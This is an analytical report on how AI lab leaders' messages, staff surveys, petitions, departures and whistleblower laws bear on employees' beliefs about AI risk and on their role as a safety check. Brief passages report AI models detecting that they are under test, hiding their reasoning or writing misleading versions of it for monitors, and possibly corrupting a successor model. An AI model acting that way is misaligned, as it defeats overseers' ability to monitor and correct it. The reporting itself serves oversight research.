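At other organisations, employees heard the official view for years and did not adopt it. The physicist Richard Feynman found an example at NASA while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

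In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then answered 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Writing the answers down stopped the engineers from adjusting theirs to fit the manager's.

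This was an informal poll by an investigator after a disaster. The engineers may have become more pessimistic since the accident, and the managers had decisions to defend. Feynman was unsure whether the managers believed their own figure. They might have used it to reassure the government and keep their funding, or they might have believed it because they talked so little with their engineers. The engineers' estimate was far closer to the actual loss rate. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, or about one flight in 68.

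Boeing is a more recent case. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the company's leaders repeatedly told staff that safety came first and encouraged them to report problems. Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which published its report in February 2024 after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents, looking at seven surveys and interviewing more than 250 people. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Many interviewees doubted that they could report a problem openly without retaliation.

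The panel also gave a practical reason for this doubt. Boeing had reorganised the unit in which its own employees check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, partly to protect them from interference. The experts thought the new structure was better but believed managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Employees could therefore weigh the promise against their managers' control over their pay. The panel's findings are about trust in the reporting system. It did not measure how dangerous employees thought the aircraft were, and it had no comparison company.

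Gaps like those at NASA and Boeing can last because employees often don't tell their bosses about their concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from industries such as consulting, finance and the media for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Many also worried about damaging a relationship, expected that speaking up would make no difference, or feared punishment.

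Forty people is a small sample, and they were recalling events from their whole working lives, so the 85% does not mean that most employees are withholding a concern at any given moment. Many concerns were about a colleague's competence or how the organisation was run, and few were about physical danger. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the percentage. Someone who fears a reputation for complaining will stay silent even at a company that has never fired anyone for speaking up, so a promise not to retaliate won't help much.

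### How far the results carry over to AI labs

AI labs differ from these workplaces in that nobody has experienced the worst harms lab staff worry about, evidence about those harms arrives slowly, and many staff are experts who can check some of what their leaders tell them.

The shuttle shows how much slow feedback matters. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Suppose that before the first launch, an observer had thought the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 were equally likely to be right. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% if the engineers are right and almost 100% if the managers are. After those 24 flights, the observer should still think there is a 44% chance that the engineers are right. The loss of the 25th should then raise that to above 99%, because a loss is a thousand times more likely if the engineers are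 right.

An employee who has seen an AI lab release 24 models without a catastrophe is in much the same position as that observer before the 25th launch. The successes are evidence of safety, but weak evidence, and leaders can easily present it as stronger than it is. NASA learned how risky the shuttle was by losing one, but a lab can't wait for an equivalent disaster if it would kill everyone. It has to learn from smaller incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and people can reasonably disagree about what to conclude from them.

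This probably gives leaders' messages more influence over risk beliefs at an AI lab than in a factory, where everyone can see a missing guard rail. It also gives more influence to everything else that shapes opinion, including colleagues, friends and the arguments people make in their jobs. The self-persuasion effect should apply to those who warn as well as those who reassure. A safety researcher who spends years arguing that AI is dangerous may become more certain of it than the evidence justifies, just as a salesperson may become too sure that it is safe.

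| Result | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zohar and Polachek: supervisors' talk changed safety climate and hazards | Well for priorities, poorly for risk beliefs | Staff can see what managers reward, but the study did not measure perceived danger |
| Babenko and colleagues: staff donated to the chief executive's candidates | Well for public statements | Signing a letter is also a visible act that a boss may like or dislike |
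| Guiso and colleagues: advertised values hardly mattered | Fairly well for published principles | Labs' leaders also talk to staff directly and often |
| Maitlis: leaders who spoke alone produced narrow accounts | Partly | Lab staff can also read leaks, the press and rivals' posts |
| Cheng and colleagues: securitisation managers did not foresee the crash | Fairly well as a warning | Experts with money at stake missed a danger in their own field |
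| Schwardmann and colleagues: preparing to argue a side changed beliefs | Well in direction, unknown in size | Staff defend their employer for years, but most of them chose it |
| Feynman: engineers did not adopt managers' estimates | Well for staff who test models | They see faults for themselves |
| Boeing panel: staff doubted that reporting was safe | Well | Labs also promise not to retaliate |
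| Milliken and colleagues: most people had withheld a concern | Well | The reasons they gave are common to most workplaces |

Expertise alone does not protect people from believing what their company tells them. The securitisation managers bought houses near the top of the market despite their expertise, while NASA's engineers kept their risk estimates far above those of their managers. One likely reason for the difference is what they saw at work. Shuttle engineers examined cracked turbine blades after flights, whereas securitisation managers watched house prices rise year after year. Experts can resist a message more easily when their own work regularly produces evidence against it.

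At an AI lab, this would make some staff much harder to persuade than others. Someone who tests models and often catches them misbehaving has evidence that leaders can't explain away in an all-hands talk. Coxon, for example, described models that detect when researchers are testing them. A recruiter or product manager has mostly seen releases go well. If leaders' reassurances change anyone's mind, they are more likely to change the recruiter's. A survey that averaged the two groups could miss this difference, so researchers should report results by job.

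Even the people who test models can check only some claims. They can find out whether a model refused a dangerous request, but an engineer has little more evidence than a recruiter for judging the premises behind staying in the AI race.

The factory experiment suggests that direct managers may matter more than chief executives. Workers there heard from their supervisor every day and could compare what he said with what he praised. Even Amodei's staff hear from him only every two weeks. If a team leader responds to a worrying test result by asking how soon the model can ship, the team learns what the company rewards, whatever Amodei said at the last meeting. Nearly everything the public knows about communication inside AI labs comes from chief executives' memos and meetings, so it may leave out the most influential messages.

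Owning shares is also unlikely to keep employees' beliefs accurate. The securitisation managers risked their own money, and larger prizes did not clearly make the debaters less biased. Anthropic's November stock market listing adds another complication for its staff. Guiso and colleagues found that employees of publicly traded companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. They suggest this is partly because staff can hear what a chief executive tells shareholders, which makes it harder to tell each group something different. The evidence that going public lowers the ratings is thin. They had data from before and after a listing for only two firms, and integrity ratings fell at one and rose slightly at the other.

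The researchers in these studies never randomly varied what a leader said about a danger and then asked employees privately how dangerous they thought it was. AI labs could run such an experiment more easily than most companies. Before an all-hands about a new model, a lab could send a random half of its staff the test results and the other half a summary from leadership, and ask everyone for an anonymous estimate of the risk before and after. The lab would have to give the second group the test results soon afterwards, and staff would trust that their answers were anonymous only if an outside body held them.

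## What signature counts, surveys and departures show about staff beliefs

Nobody has published a measurement of how dangerous a lab's staff thought AI was before and after an explanation from their leaders. Outsiders have to infer staff beliefs from petitions, resignations, a few surveys and what employees tell journalists.

### Three petitions at OpenAI

In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees demanded Sam Altman's return. By early March 2026, 98 employees had signed the letter on military limits, and 394 signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement that summer, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, but its exact size on each date is uncertain, so the table gives shares for a workforce of 3,000 to 6,000.

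| Petition | OpenAI names | Share of workforce | Request | Leaders' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | 747 | 97% | Altman's return and a new board | Executives supported it |
| Military limits, February to March 2026 | 98 | 1.6% to 3.3% | That leaders refuse two military uses | Altman claimed the same red lines, then signed a deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 394 | 7% to 13% | That the US government support tools for slowing AI | The company endorsed it |

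The 2023 letter was about who should run OpenAI, so it can't be the starting point of a trend in fear of AI. If these shares measured alarm, nearly all of the company's staff would have feared AI in 2023, hardly any in March 2026, and about a tenth by July.

The two petitions of 2026 are easier to compare. Four times as many people signed in July as in March, and OpenAI's workforce can't have quadrupled in between, so the share of staff who signed must have risen. But signing had also become much easier, because the July signatories had their employer's approval to ask the government to act, while those in March were opposing a kind of contract that their own chief executive had just agreed to.

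Both counts could have come from a workforce whose beliefs never changed. Suppose OpenAI had 4,500 employees throughout, and 30% of them feared serious harm from AI. The March letter would get 98 names if 7% of the worried employees and 0.1% of the others signed. The July statement would get 394 if 25% of the worried employees and 1.8% of the others signed. With different signing rates, the same counts would fit a workforce with twice as many worried employees, or half as many.

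The three petitions also reached largely different people. Even if all 770 people employed in 2023 had stayed, they would have made up at most about a quarter of the workforce by 2026.

*Pacing the Frontier* states that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond our ability to understand or control it, and at least 394 people at OpenAI were willing to say so publicly by signing it in July. But one signatory might have meant a 2% risk and another 60%. The signatories' comments also show different concerns. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that safety efforts might fail to keep up with the pace of development. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, wrote that he saw an American-backed effort as vital to "the liberties of the free world".

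### Counting departures

Departures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have left anyway. If a tenth of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees left each year for ordinary reasons, about ten would leave every week. A second researcher leaving within days of Jacob Coxon in September 2026 therefore needs no special explanation.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's safety staff left within several months in 2024. If he is right, that rate is far above ordinary turnover and suggests that something drove safety researchers out, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs about AI had changed.

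### Surveys by outsiders

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. The questions cover concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and where they can take them. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved the questions. Judging by AIWI's list of topics, the survey is mainly about why employees stay silent and does not cover how likely or how bad they think harm from AI is.

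AIWI has promised a report, but it gives no sample size or response rate on the survey page. Anyone at the six labs can take part, so a response rate would be hard to calculate even afterwards. AIWI says it won't rank the companies, which removes one reason for employees to make their own look good. However, its privacy promises are confusing, because it advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch people who only pretend to work at a lab. Both statements could be true if AIWI looks only at how people move through the questions, but an employee who already fears retaliation may not risk taking part.

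A policy brief, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, cites anonymous surveys as evidence that employees fear retaliation. That is plausible after the episodes at OpenAI, but without knowing who answered the surveys, nobody can tell whether one in ten employees is afraid or nine in ten.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements about what labs should do, and 98% agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before deploying it. The response rate is known, but the sample is less suitable for studying staff beliefs because the figures combine lab employees with outsiders. Agreement also doesn't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, since people can support testing whether they think one is likely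 or merely possible.

### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

Anthropic has polled employees about new models since at least May 2025. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests Anthropic ran. The polls are about what a model can do rather than how dangerous it is. But the two are connected, because a model that could replace researchers might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep up.

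In February 2026 Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. The company then contacted the other five. It reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or rated the model lower on reflection. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

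Anthropic relied mainly on this poll when it decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached an important risk threshold, because the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish a report explaining how it had contained the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. It promised to publish such a report anyway, so less depended on the poll.

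Anthropic had good reason to check some of the answers, because several of the five respondents had contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But the company checked only the answers on one side.

This kind of follow-up can bias a poll even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 think the model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the four believers and three of the 12 doubters will say "likely", for a total of six. If the company clears up the confusion with only those six, the three doubters will change their answers and the final count will be three. The company won't contact the fourth believer, who said "unlikely" by mistake. Contacting all 16 would produce the correct count of four.

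METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies further problems. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The lowest answer covered everything below a 50% chance, so it grouped someone who thought 45% with someone who thought 0%. Anthropic also told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and above the crucial question it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

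METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based that view on outside evidence, including months of public use, because it did not think the poll was enough.

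The sample was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time.

When Anthropic polled 18 people about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, one said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. The company did not follow up with them this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue". In the published results, the share of polled staff who took the possibility seriously rose from 0% for the earlier model to 28% for Mythos Preview, but in their first answers it went from 31% to 28%.

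Outsiders reading a company's summary can't tell whether a respondent who changed an answer corrected a mistake, changed their mind, or gave in to an employer who knows their name. Respondents would be more tempted to give in if the question were whether they trusted their leaders. An employer that wants to clarify answers should therefore contact all respondents, or a random sample of them, and publish the results from before and after.

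Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a third party should ideally survey and interview lab staff and report the results. METR did part of this in the autumn. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewed its employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 people (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was measuring how much AI had sped up the company's research, not what staff feared. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

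An outsider can still reach a different judgement from the employer's. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What employees told Axios in November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Axios published the report on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's stock market listing. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Sources said the most advanced models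 sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Multiple employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed that many of its staff had such doubts.

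Two dozen people are too few to show how common a view is. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had around 10,000 employees between them. If 5% of them doubted that the models could be released safely, that would be 500 people, more than enough to supply every source in the article. Employees who think the models are safe to release also have little reason to call a journalist. Some of the people who spoke to Mills about the debates didn't work at the companies, and readers can't tell how many sources held each job or each opinion.

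Anonymity also allows frightened people to speak. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers less than two months earlier over their handling of sensitive information, so employees who discussed unreleased models with a reporter took a real risk and probably meant what they said.

The sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that tests had shown that the new models were difficult or even impossible to control. If the sources are right, this is one of the clearest signs of lab employees changing their minds about risk. They would have done so because of the models, as Coxon seems to have done, rather than because of anything a leader told them.

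The complaint about executives is surprising, because by then Amodei and Altman had both called for limits on the pace of AI development. Some staff may have become alarmed faster than their leaders, or decided that the companies' decisions did not match their leaders' warnings. They may also have had other executives in mind. In any case, a chief executive who publicly shares employees' fears does not necessarily win their trust.

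### The five episodes compared

Companies sometimes changed their policies or official positions during these episodes, and such changes are easier to document than changes in staff beliefs. After the 2024 revelations about exit agreements, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which made it an exception among AI companies, according to AIWI. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

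| Episode | What leaders said | Costly act | What staff did | What the company changed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The firing had nothing to do with safety, and the board would not explain it | A threat to quit, made cheaper by Microsoft's job offers | 747 of 770 signed the letter | Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats | Coordination |
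| OpenAI, 2024 | The exit terms were a mistake, and there was more to do on safety | None clearly | Safety researchers left, and some signed *A Right to Warn* | Dropped most non-disparagement terms and published its whistleblowing policy | Selection, after years of silence |
| Military contracts, 2018 to 2026 | Google and OpenAI defended their contracts, and Anthropic defended its refusal | Anthropic's refusal, at an uncertain net cost | Open letters, some resignations and a union campaign | Google left Maven but signed in 2026, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | Coordination, with some silence at Google |
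| July to September 2026 | The danger is real, and the industry should control its pace | Limited, mainly giving evaluators more access | 1,171 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon resigned | Anthropic opened up to evaluators and raised its risk rating | Coordination, with some updating from work with the models |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | The three researchers broke rules, and staff may raise concerns | None | The three published a letter, and few colleagues spoke publicly | OpenAI accepted their recommendations and let in outside assessors | Silence, mainly on the researchers' word |

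Each of these episodes has a better explanation than a leader's message changing what staff privately believed about the danger. But the table is based on public acts such as letters and resignations. An employee who believes a reassurance has no reason for either, so such changes in belief could be common at the labs and still be missing from the table.

### A study that could settle the matter

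To find out whether leaders' messages change beliefs, an independent research group would have to survey the same employees repeatedly, including those who leave. The company would give the researchers a staff list so that they could draw a random sample and calculate a response rate. Each participant would provide a personal email address and make up a code. The researchers would store the addresses separately from the answers and use the codes to match each person's answers across rounds. They would keep sending surveys to people for at least a year after they left.

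Participants would give one percentage for the chance of serious harm from AI and another for harm from their own lab's models. They would also estimate how bad the harm would be, what their colleagues would answer, and which ways of raising a concern would get them fired. If their estimates of colleagues' fears jumped after an all-hands but their own risk estimates stayed the same, the meeting would have helped them coordinate without changing their beliefs about AI. METR advised Anthropic to use larger samples and more neutral wording in its polls, and to offer finer answer options or let respondents enter any percentage. These changes would help here too.

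Researchers would need to survey participants once before any controversy, then every few months. When leaders scheduled an important all-hands meeting, a random half of the participants would answer the day before it and the rest the day after. If the two halves differed by more than chance would produce, the cause would be the meeting or something else that happened that day.

Following individuals also makes it possible to separate updating from selection. Let A₁ be the average risk estimate of all staff in one round and A₂ the average in the next. Let S₁ and S₂ be the averages, in the same two rounds, of the people who were there for both. Then

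A₂ − A₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + (S₁ − A₁) + (A₂ − S₂)

The three terms on the right are the effects of people changing their minds, leaving and joining. Suppose a lab has 100 employees whose average estimate is 12%. Twenty leave, and the remaining 80, who had averaged 10%, become more worried and now average 11%. The lab also hires 80 people, who average 5%. Its overall average falls four points to 8%. Updating added one point, departures took away two and recruitment took away three. In a survey that reported only the two overall averages, staff would appear to have been reassured, even though those who stayed had become more worried.

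This works only if people answer honestly. Survey researchers have a method called randomised response for questions that people are afraid to answer. Each participant privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Are you keeping a safety concern from your managers?" Those who roll a one or a two say yes regardless, and the others tell the truth. No single "yes" then gives anyone away, but the researchers can still work out the total. If p is the true share of people withholding a concern, the share who say yes should be

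1/3 + (2/3) × p

If half of the participants say yes, p is 25%. But at this level the study needs about three times as many participants to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

The company should see only group results, and none for teams so small that colleagues could guess who said what. It should be able to remove trade secrets before publication but not block the report. METR's review in May did not meet this standard, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not use that right.

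Employees would also have to trust whoever ran the study. METR has better access to the labs than almost any other outsider, but OpenAI's staff have just seen the company fire METR's main technical contact there. A university with no other work with the labs might get franker answers, if the companies gave it access.

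## Can employees serve as a safety check?

Employees can stop a dangerous decision only if some of them notice the problem, judge it dangerous and are willing to speak up, and if others then join them and together they make their leaders act. What leaders say and do can help or hinder each of these steps.

| What has to happen | How leaders can hinder it | How leaders can help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the danger | Confine test results to a few teams | Circulate the results, including bad ones |
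| They judge it to be a danger | Reassure them, or give them a case to defend in public | Show the evidence and admit what nobody knows |
| They are willing to speak | Fire someone without explaining which rule they broke | Write clear rules and act on reports |
| Others join them | Close the forums where staff can see who objects | Take hostile questions in front of everyone |
| Leaders act | Treat the objection as disloyalty | Commit in advance to a rule that staff can check |

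If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, all five happen about 33% of the time. A law that raised the chance of someone speaking from 80% to 95% would increase that only to 39%. Some cases need fewer steps, since one engineer with a clear document can go straight to a regulator, but the regulator then has to be able to make the company act.

Employees' biggest advantage over outsiders is that they are better placed to notice problems. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models for signs of scheming against their developers, added that a model could do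 harm inside a company long before release, for instance by corrupting its own successor. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. Staff work with unfinished models every day. However, they can notice only what they see or are told about, and many Google researchers, for example, did not know that their company was negotiating a classified contract.

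### Why it matters whether staff think alike

Having more employees who could spot a problem makes an alarm more likely only to the extent that they think independently. Suppose a system is dangerous and each of 20 employees has a 10% chance of saying so. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one raises the alarm is about 88%. If one message from the chief executive makes them all think alike, either everyone raises the alarm or nobody does, and the chance can fall to 10%.

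Most workplaces lie somewhere in between. If k is the number of independent judgements in the group, then

chance of at least one alarm = 1 − 0.9^k

If ten people adopt the chief executive's view and the other ten think for themselves, k is 11 and the chance is 69%.

| How the 20 form their views | Chance that at least one raises the alarm | Chance that at least five do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently | 88% | 4% |
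| Ten share one view and ten judge independently | 69% | 10% |
| Five teams of four, each with its own shared view | 41% | 8% |
| Everyone shares one view | 10% | 10% |

An average of two people raise the alarm in every row, so a survey that reported only the average level of concern would not reveal the problem. Even an alarming message can cause this problem. If a frightening speech made everyone think alike and gave them a 60% chance of raising the alarm together, the group would still be less likely to raise it than 20 independent people with a 10% chance each.

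The last column shows that shared beliefs also have an advantage. Leaders can ignore one objector more easily than five, and five people who think independently will rarely all object together. A lab would do best if staff judged the evidence separately and then compared notes, so that one person's alarm made the others re-examine the evidence. One easy method is to have people write down their estimates before the chief executive speaks, much as Feynman had NASA's engineers and their manager write down theirs.

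Independent judgement also produces more false alarms. If each of the 20 employees had a 1% chance of raising an alarm about a safe system, the lab would face at least one false alarm about 18% of the time, so somebody has to investigate each alarm before anyone halts a project. No lab's employees are fully independent, because they read the same papers and run many of the same tests.

### Researchers' bargaining power

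Leaders have more reason to act on a warning from someone they can't easily replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, described how a small group of elite researchers was using this leverage. The best researchers are so scarce that competition for them in 2025 drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

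In the clearest example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also told Axios they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits.

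The employees may be taking too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. All of these influences would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, and an opponent has little reason to flatter the researchers, but a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

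A company can also give up donations and positions on bills relatively easily. Axios did not report that researchers had stopped OpenAI from training or releasing a model, a concession that could cost the company far more than $25 million. The leverage belongs mainly to a few star employees, and a recruiter or contractor who notices something alarming has much less. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, so scarce skills do not protect everyone.

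This bargaining power may not last. If models take over more of the research, companies will need their researchers less around the time that, by the companies' own account, the danger is growing.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account of this kind of leverage in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Leaders listen more to people who might actually leave, but those people lose that leverage once they go.

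Hirschman started with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so losing these customers did them little harm. It also freed managers from their loudest critics.

A lab can lose much of its employee safety check when a few watchful people leave. Suppose 20 employees could each independently raise an alarm about a problem. Five are especially watchful and have a 30% chance each of doing so, while the other 15 have a 3% chance each. Together they have an 89% chance of raising at least one alarm. If the five watchful employees resign in protest, the chance drops to 37%, even though three quarters of the group remains. Hiring five replacements who resemble the other 15 would raise it only to 46%.

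A threat to leave is most useful while leaders can still grant what the employee wants and would suffer if she left. The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 met both conditions and worked within days. A researcher whose managers already find her a nuisance has little leverage, because her resignation solves a problem for them. If she leaves, the company loses someone who is good at spotting risks, with no benefit to safety unless people outside the company listen to her.

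Employees sometimes serve as a safety check. Two days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Semafor reported that senators of both parties were working on an AI safety bill. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Semafor's sources said that his resignation had largely motivated the bill. The sources were anonymous, and lawmakers were also worried about the summer's cyberattacks, so he may have added urgency to work that would have happened anyway. Even so, he probably had more influence on Congress by leaving than he could have had as an employee with four months on a pretraining team. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged employees from using their departures to exert this kind of influence.

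Hirschman also considered organisations whose effects reach people who have left. An engineer who quits a polluting factory still breathes the polluted air. In such cases, he argued, people may stay because they fear that things would get worse without them. He thought this could be reasonable but was open to abuse, and gave the example of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues could predict their objections and discount them. An AI lab could treat its best-known pessimists the same way. Their freedom to say that AI might kill everyone is a stronger check if the company sometimes changes its plans in response.

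### Objections to relying on staff

Many employees own shares, so they would lose money if a warning held up a valuable product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists having no equity in the company as a condition for outsiders who assess its models. Many of Anthropic's own staff would not meet this condition. Shares also give employees a reason to prevent a disaster that could destroy the shares' value, but the securitisation managers had money at stake before 2008 and still missed the danger. Some people do put safety before money. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose equity that Tech Policy Press puts at nearly $2 million. But few people would make such a sacrifice, so a check that requires one will usually fail. Shares matter less when staff only have to pass on facts, because a test result is the same whoever reports it.

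Labs also choose their staff partly for their views. This can help, since someone who worries about AI is more likely to look for problems. But employees may also share the same blind spots before any leader has spoken to them. Anthropic's staff might quickly notice a model that deceives its testers but be slow to question whether their company should be competing to build advanced AI. Hiring people with different views would help, but culture interviews probably make that harder.

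One objection to using employees as a safety check is that nobody elected them. When a few highly paid researchers change what a company tells lawmakers, the public has no say in it, and Curi found policymakers frustrated with companies that opposed regulation at some points and supported it at others. But nobody elected the chief executives either, and the objection applies much more to staff who make decisions, such as vetoing a product, than to staff who warn a regulator about a danger, because they are giving information to people who answer to voters.

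The most serious objection comes from OpenAI in 2023, when the board used its formal power to remove the chief executive. Almost all employees signed a letter threatening to quit, which was their strongest leverage, and helped defeat the board. Many signatories had defensible reasons, but employees can use that leverage just as effectively for a leader they like as for a cause they believe in. A better hotline would not change that, though a board that explained its reasons early and had heard staff concerns directly for months would have a better chance of keeping employees on its side.

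### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53 makes it safer for employees to raise concerns, but mostly for a limited group. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As long as they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, they can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers, among others. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it.

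The burden of proof may matter most. An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That should make retaliation much easier to prove, although she still has to go to court.

For a report of danger to be protected, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI worries that these thresholds will deter employees from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI failure that exactly. An employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, could not have been sure that a report would qualify.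 The risk must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control, so a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out would generally fall outside the definition.

Every employee, covered or not, can report a suspected violation of the law. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not distinguish between audiences inside and outside the company, so it might apply to an all-hands meeting, though courts would have to decide. It would cover a leader who lied about a test result, but not one who sincerely repeated an error.

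Contractors have no such protection. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. Early drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. LawAI adds that outside evaluators are not protected either. The law also covers reports only to certain recipients, which do not include journalists or METR, so it would probably not have settled the dispute over the researchers OpenAI fired in October.

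Even a perfect report may achieve little. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year. This will be the first regular public record of such reports, but a low number could mean that the labs were safe, that staff were afraid to report or that their leaders had reassured them.

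Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. In August, Tech Policy Press was still urging Congress to pass and improve these proposals.

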